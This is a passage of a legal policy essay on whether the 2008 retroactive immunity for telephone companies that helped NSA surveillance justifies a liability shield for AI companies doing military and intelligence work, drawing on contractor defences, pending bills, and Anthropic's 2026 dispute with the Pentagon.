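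### Defences for government contractors

Section 802 leaves a company's other defences intact. The best known is the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter had crashed into the sea and its co-pilot had drowned. His father argued that he could not escape because the hatch opened outwards and the water pressure held it shut. The Court held that a military supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

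A company that sells a general-purpose AI model would have trouble meeting *Boyle*'s first condition. The Court gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number and happens to get hatches that open outwards. The government has made no decision about the hatches that the courts need to protect. An agency that buys access to a commercial model has likewise made no decision about most of the model's behaviour. OpenAI would also struggle to blame the government for how its safety system works, because its contract leaves the company "full discretion" over that system. A company that trained a model to detailed military requirements would have a better chance, provided it had disclosed the model's known errors. Neither kind of company could use *Boyle* against a claim under FISA or the Wiretap Act, because the defence displaces state law and those are federal statutes.

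An older rule protects contractors who carry out the government's instructions. In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), the Navy had hired a marketing company to send recruiting text messages to people who had agreed to receive them, but messages went to people who had not. The Supreme Court refused to let the company share the government's immunity because the company had allegedly broken both federal law and the Navy's instructions.

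An AI company could say that, unlike the marketing company, it had followed its instructions. But the rule also requires that the government had validly authorised the work, and it is hard to argue that an agency validly authorised an illegal use. The phrase "lawful operational use" helps a company argue that it never agreed to anything illegal. But it gives the company no official assurance that a particular operation is legal, which the telephone companies' letters at least claimed to provide.

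The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers stronger protection, if it applies. The Act lets the President require companies to accept defence orders and fill them ahead of other work. A company is not liable for damages for acts that result from complying with such an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The company does not need a certification from the Attorney General. In the 1970s the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas invoked this protection against an airline whose jets had arrived late because military orders came first. It is less clear whether the protection covers a third party harmed by what the company supplied. Nothing in the May announcement suggests that the government ordered the eight companies to take part, but defence contracts often carry a priority rating under the Act, and the full terms are secret.

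The Act does not require the government to reimburse a company that ends up paying a claim. Two makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide the military sprayed in Vietnam, had produced it under government orders and later contributed to a settlement with veterans. They sued the government to recover the money, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in *Hercules v. United States* (1996) because the government had never promised to indemnify them.

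Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, and the executive order that implements it let an agency agree to cover a company's losses from risks that the contract defines as "unusually hazardous or nuclear", beyond what the company's insurance pays. The standard clause excludes losses caused by the wilful misconduct or bad faith of the company's senior officials. Agencies have mostly used the law for physical dangers such as nuclear materials and rocket fuel. It might suit an AI model that helps choose targets, but it is much less obviously suited to a large privacy judgment. A lawsuit against the company would still go ahead, as it would have under the indemnification that Congress considered for the telephone companies.

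Secrecy may protect AI companies more than any of these rules. The customers in *Jewel* could not prove that the government had intercepted their communications, even after years of leaks and official admissions. Someone suing an AI company would likewise have to prove that an agency had run a particular model on their data, and the government could claim the state secrets privilege over that evidence. But the same secrecy could keep the company from defending itself, as it did the telephone companies.

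### Proposals for new protection

Three proposals and a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats show fairly well what lawmakers have offered AI companies.

| Measure | What triggers protection | Who decides | Claims barred | What the company must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (federal) | A licensed professional uses the AI in work for a client | A court | Civil claims over the AI's errors, except for reckless or wilful misconduct | Publish and update documents on the model's design, limits and instructions | Introduced June 2025; expires with this Congress in January 2027 unless passed |
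| Illinois SB 3444 | An advanced model plays a part in a very large disaster | A court | Claims over the disaster, unless the developer caused it intentionally or recklessly | Publish safety and transparency reports | Before the state senate in April 2026 |
| Latta's amendment (federal) | Companies share information about listed AI risks, or agree to delay a model because of them | A court, but federal antitrust officials can defeat the exemption | Antitrust claims | Prove good faith and an exclusive safety purpose; notify officials before a joint delay | Proposed June 2026; not law |
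| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | A company shares information about cyber threats | A court | Claims over the sharing, including antitrust claims | Remove personal information unrelated to the threat | Renewed in February 2026, to 30 September 2026 |

Senator Cynthia Lummis wrote the RISE Act for doctors, lawyers and engineers who use AI. They would stay responsible for their own work, and the developer would be immune if it had told them enough about the model for them to judge when to rely on it. An intelligence analyst normally has neither a professional licence nor a client, so the bill would give little protection to a company working with the NSA.

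The Illinois bill, which OpenAI supported, covers only disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. It could apply if a model in military use failed catastrophically, but secret surveillance of a million people would not meet the threshold. A state also cannot cancel federal claims under FISA or the Wiretap Act.

Representative Bob Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) addresses a different risk, that AI companies could break antitrust law by cooperating on safety. It would let them exchange information about dangers such as AI-assisted weapons, loss of human control over a model, or theft of a model by a foreign adversary. It would also let them agree to delay training or releasing a model if they first told the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission which danger they were addressing and the scope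 of the delay. Price-fixing and dividing up markets would stay illegal.

Section 802 lets the Attorney General have a case dismissed by certifying facts in secret. Latta's amendment would not give the Attorney General that power, but would let the Attorney General remove the exemption by finding that the companies were acting in bad faith. A company would have to raise the defence itself and prove that it probably met the conditions. The amendment would not affect suits by people harmed by the companies' models.

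The 2015 cybersecurity law is closer to section 802 in effect, since it requires courts to promptly dismiss any suit over information sharing that follows its rules. But it covers warnings about hacking, not help with an agency's own surveillance. Congress let it expire in September 2025 and then renewed it retroactively, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Companies that share such information without the law's protection risk scrutiny and penalties from regulators, according to Global Finance's *Cybersecurity Data Sharing Faces Liability Deadline* (2026).

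A newer Senate proposal on telecommunications security would limit companies' liability and states' power to act against them. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, criticized it in November in the group's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*. He thought it reckless to reduce companies' liability just as AI was uncovering security flaws much faster.

The bill that deals most directly with AI companies and the NSA would not give the companies immunity from lawsuits. Section 701 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) covers companies that supply AI to the intelligence agencies or the Defense Department. They and the NSA would exchange information about foreign attempts to break into AI systems, copy models or misuse them, and the section would shield what the companies share from public disclosure.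 It needs redrafting, because it defines a "covered person" as a United States citizen, which is an odd way to describe a corporation. The committee approved the bill 14–3 in May, according to *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved its own version in July, and the two chambers must still agree on a text.

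## How far the 2008 law supports a shield for AI companies

The 2008 law bears on only one of the protections that AI companies might want. Section 802 protects companies accused of helping an intelligence agency, and its supporters argued mainly that the government had asked for the help and vouched for its legality. The government doesn't request accidents or the misuse of a chatbot by a customer, so the law offers no support for measures like the Illinois bill on large disasters. The case is harder when a model picks the wrong target in an operation the government requested, but the senators in 2008 were debating whether a request was legal, not whether a company's equipment worked.

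### Who has made the comparison

Hardly anyone seems to have compared the telephone companies' immunity with AI companies' work for the government. The closest comparison comes from the lawsuits over Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use of its model, Claude. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy & Technology supported Anthropic in a brief attached to their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). They argued that a contract allowing "all lawful uses" protects the public poorly, because the executive branch often decides in secret what is lawful. One of their examples was StellarWind, the NSA's warrantless surveillance programme, which government lawyers approved in secret memoranda that outside experts widely rejected once they could read them. They were comparing the government's conduct then and now, not AT&T with an AI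 company.

Other writers use the Bush years in much the same way. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers, cites the Bush administration's legal opinions to show that, in some cases, whatever a president thinks is legal may count as legal. Strover (2026), in *The Anthropic Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics*, uses the programme as an example of how talk of emergency leads to unchecked power. Cindy Cohn, then the head of EFF, discussed her organisation's NSA lawsuits with Hendrix (2026) in *Cindy Cohn on How to Sustain the Fight Against Authoritarianism*. She said that AI lets the government do far more with such data than it could after 2001, when it could only trace who had been in contact with whom. She did not mention the immunity that ended the case against AT&T.

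People looking for corporate precedents tend to choose ones other than the 2008 law. National Law Review's *From Clipper Chips to Claude* (2026) covers a 1990s plan to give the government a back door into encrypted calls, Apple's refusal to help unlock an iPhone, and Google's withdrawal from a project that analysed drone footage. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology site Techdirt, also discussed the Apple case in an interview with Nilay Patel, *Anthropic doesn’t trust the Pentagon, and neither should you*. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor who opposes special legal treatment for AI companies, compares their requests to Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. She argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that three decades of Section 230 left technology investors and executives used to operating outside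 ordinary law.

Nobody seems to have made a full case for or against using the 2008 law as a model for AI companies. Testing that idea means applying the senators' arguments to a different industry.

### Relying on the government's word

The 2008 argument that immunity was fair depended on the circumstances of autumn 2001, when officials secretly assured the telephone companies that the surveillance was lawful. A company that signs an AI contract with the Pentagon, by contrast, has weeks or months to negotiate, its lawyers help draft the terms, and it can read what critics think of them.

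OpenAI received plenty of such criticism. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded its first agreement looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the company added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance. EFF objected to the word "intentionally", because the government has insisted for years that it picks up Americans' messages only incidentally while looking for foreigners'. OpenAI officials said that "lawful" meant lawful on the day they signed, but a national security lawyer consulted for an Astral Codex Ten post thought this a very unusual reading and doubted that the limits would stay the same if the law changed. A company that had these warnings before any harm occurred would find it hard to say later that it had trusted the government and been surprised.

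The best reply is that the company agrees to a contract, not to any particular operation. Once the model is on a classified network, an agency may use it in ways the company's negotiators never heard about. If one of those uses is illegal, the government has broken its promise, and the company can fairly say it was deceived. But a deceived company already has a defence under the surveillance statutes, because it had no reason to know that the messages were illegally intercepted. Secrecy may make that defence hard to prove, but the company that would gain most from immunity is one that did have reason to know.

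The argument would apply much better if, after another attack, officials secretly asked an AI company to search intercepted calls and gave it a letter from the Attorney General. That could well happen. Even then, the company's lawyers would know how the telephone companies' letters had fallen short and could ask for the written statement that FISA has called for since 1978. Section 802 would protect a company that relied on that statement to help an intelligence agency.

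According to a 2006 *USA Today* story that Truthdig recounts, Qwest's lawyers wanted the NSA to take its request for customers' calling records to the FISA court or get a letter of authorisation from the Attorney General's office. The government refused to do either, so Qwest declined the request. If the story is right, a telephone company could ask whether such a request was legal even in the months after the September 11 attacks, and the government's response could help it judge.

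### Cooperation with and without immunity

Supporters of the 2008 law predicted that companies would stop helping if Congress left them exposed to lawsuits. Qwest's refusal fits that prediction, and it left the NSA's database without records from parts of 14 western and north-western states. The agency pressed Qwest by appealing to its patriotism and pointing out that it was the only large carrier holding out. But the request came without the legal papers required by FISA, the 1978 surveillance law, and the law was meant to make companies refuse such requests. A promise of immunity might have changed Qwest's mind. Whether that would have been good depends on whether the programme was legal.

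Yahoo refused to comply with directives that the government served on it in November 2007 under the Protect America Act, even though the Act gave it immunity for complying. It argued in the FISA court that the directives violated its users' constitutional rights. Court records declassified in 2014 show that Yahoo lost in April 2008, faced a threatened fine of $250,000 a day, and began handing over data in May. Retroactive immunity became law in July, two months after Yahoo began complying, and Yahoo lost its appeal in August.

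AT&T went on helping the NSA after 2008. In 2015 the *New York Times* and ProPublica reported on NSA documents, leaked by Snowden, in which officials praised the company's "extreme willingness to help". AT&T had installed surveillance equipment in at least 17 of its US internet hubs, and in 2011 it began supplying more than 1.1 billion domestic mobile-phone records a day. The immunity may have encouraged AT&T's cooperation, but the partnership dated from 1985, and the NSA paid for the work.

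Three companies are too few to show how much immunity matters, especially when they differed in so many other ways. After 2008 the law that protected companies from lawsuits also compelled them to obey directives, so AT&T's continued help might reflect the protection, the compulsion, the money or habit. Yahoo's case suggests that compulsion is enough to make an unwilling company comply. Neither case shows the effect of forgiving past conduct. The companies' brief hesitation in February 2008 is better evidence that they worry about liability, though it ended without a grant of retroactive immunity.

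There is even less sign that AI companies are holding back from government work. Eight signed up for classified work in May 2026 without a new immunity law, though the secret terms may include a promise to cover their losses. Anthropic stayed out because of two objections that immunity would not have addressed. It thought that AI-driven mass surveillance endangered basic liberties, and that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

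The government also has more alternatives than it had with Qwest. No other company could supply the calling records of Qwest's customers, whereas the Pentagon announced an outline agreement with OpenAI within hours of breaking with Anthropic. Changing suppliers can still be difficult. Before the break, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) quoted a senior official as saying that removing Claude would be "an enormous pain". Even so, it is hard to argue that the agencies will go without AI unless Congress acts.

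### Anthropic's refusal and the two rulings

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new terms, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. According to the National Law Review, the government had never applied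 this label to an American technology company.

The department had used two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco held one designation unlawful, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. Free-speech and technology organisations led by FIRE (2026) had urged that result, citing officials' public complaints about Anthropic's "ideology" and rhetoric. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation 2–1, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that both decisions can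 stand because they rest on different legal grounds, even though they describe the government's conduct very differently.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

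In the February interview, the Pentagon official promised to make sure that Anthropic would "pay a price". A company that accepts illegal work under such a threat is less to blame than one that volunteers, and a supporter of immunity could reasonably say that the government should answer for the work it coerced. Rockefeller made a similar point about the telephone companies in 2008.

However, immunity would worsen a company's incentives. A company under pressure weighs the government business it may lose by refusing against the lawsuits it may face if it agrees. Immunity removes the risk of lawsuits but leaves the threat to its business in place. It also takes away one of the few reasons for refusing that a company's lawyers can give to both shareholders and officials. According to ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO* (2007), Qwest's former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, said the government had denied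 the company contracts after he turned down an NSA request at a meeting in February 2001, months before the attacks. He was appealing a conviction for insider trading at the time and the claim helped his defence, so it is weak evidence by itself. Anthropic's experience makes it easier to believe that the government would punish a refusal.

The law already protects companies that the government openly compels. During the dispute, the Pentagon also raised the Defense Production Act, which includes such protection. If officials want that protection for a supplier, they can issue an order and take responsibility for it. A shield for companies that yield to informal threats would let officials get the same help without a formal order that anyone could challenge.

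Government pressure is a better argument for protecting companies that refuse. Congress could require a court to review a blacklisting before it takes effect, or pay the legal costs of companies that successfully challenge an unlawful demand, as the *Harvard Journal on Legislation* survey suggested in 2008. Protecting these companies might also do more to encourage cooperation. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director who sits on OpenAI's board, warned in Axios' *Not a supply chain risk* (2026) that labelling even one American AI company a risk could undo decades of work to build trust in Silicon Valley.

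### Who would discover unlawful use

Reporters and the technician Mark Klein exposed the warrantless surveillance programme, and the lawsuits only gave courts a chance to act on those revelations. A defender of immunity might add that *Jewel* never produced a ruling on the programme's legality, so barring private suits against AI companies would do the public little harm.

When a company can be sued, its lawyers have a reason to ask what an agency is doing, keep records and object. This matters more with AI because fewer outsiders are likely to see anything. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, could see the cables running into the locked room. An agency that runs a model over data it already holds, on its own classified network, leaves nothing comparable for a technician to notice. The ACLU and CDT point out that AI can process in moments datasets that once took dozens of analysts weeks or months.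 As a result, dozens fewer people are there to become alarmed and report what they see.

The remaining checks are mostly inside the government. Inspectors general can investigate, the intelligence committees can demand documents, and the FISA court oversees the surveillance brought before it. None of them is certain to learn of an AI model that an agency uses on purchased data. *Statement of Matthew Guariglia* (2026), testimony given to a House subcommittee on behalf of EFF, says that combining company and government secrecy puts these systems out of reach of plaintiffs and independent auditors, so the public might never learn of illegal acts or mistakes. Faiza Patel's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026) argues that using language models on intercepted messages also erodes the rules meant to protect Americans whose messages are among them.

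The AI company may be the outsider best placed to notice violations. OpenAI's security-cleared engineers and its filters, for example, might detect an unlawful pattern before any inspector does. Complete immunity would give the company less reason to look. Congress could avoid that by protecting only companies that promptly report suspected violations to an inspector general and the intelligence committees. Section 802 has no such condition. The 2008 law also banned state investigations, which removed the kind of local enforcement that Teachout wants as a backup in case companies gain too much influence over federal regulators.

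### The case for a shield and the case against

Of the arguments for the 2008 law, the one about secrecy applies best to AI companies. If people learned that the military had used a commercial model to search Americans' data illegally, they would not know which of the eight companies had supplied it, and might sue all of them. The seven innocent companies would be unable to clear themselves, because the government could claim privilege over which company was involved. Section 802 already lets the Attorney General clear a company that gave no help, but only if the plaintiffs allege that it helped an intelligence agency. Extending that provision to cover alleged help to the rest of the Defense Department would close this gap without excusing anyone who had broken the law.

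There is also a serious argument for a broader shield. Surveillance damages are set per person, and one model could search the data of millions of people in an afternoon. AT&T could have survived a large judgment, but a young company like Reflection might not, and fear of such a judgment could leave national-security work to a few large companies. It seems harsh to bankrupt a company for relying on the Attorney General's written certification of a specific operation if it had no sign that the certification was wrong. But a cap on damages would solve most of this problem.

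One argument against a shield is that Congress thought it was forgiving past conduct once in 2008. An AI company would now be asking for protection in advance, for work it chose and on terms it negotiated. Section 802 also protects a company for helping the government only if it had one of the official documents the law lists, so the 2008 law cannot justify a shield that drops this requirement and covers everything done under an ordinary "lawful use" contract.

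Opponents also said in 2008 that forgiving companies once would lead them to expect it again. Later events support this only in part. *Obama Seeks Immunity for Telecom Companies in NSA Data Sweeps* (Wicklander, 2014) reports that the Obama White House asked Congress in 2014 to protect companies that obeyed court orders for telephone records in good faith. This request is weak evidence for the opponents' prediction, because the law already protected good-faith compliance with such orders and a company that obeys a court is not relying on later forgiveness. Section 230 is not a close example either, since it is a standing rule that companies can read before they act.

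The telecom companies' history is stronger evidence. Communications companies relied on officials' assurances in Operation Shamrock and again after 2001, and the second time Congress gave them retroactive immunity. No AI company is known to have cited this history, and it cannot show what any executive was thinking. But a lawyer advising an AI company today could reasonably predict that a company that helps an agency in a crisis, and has officials' assurances in writing, will probably never pay damages. A second retroactive grant of immunity would make that prediction considerably more reliable.
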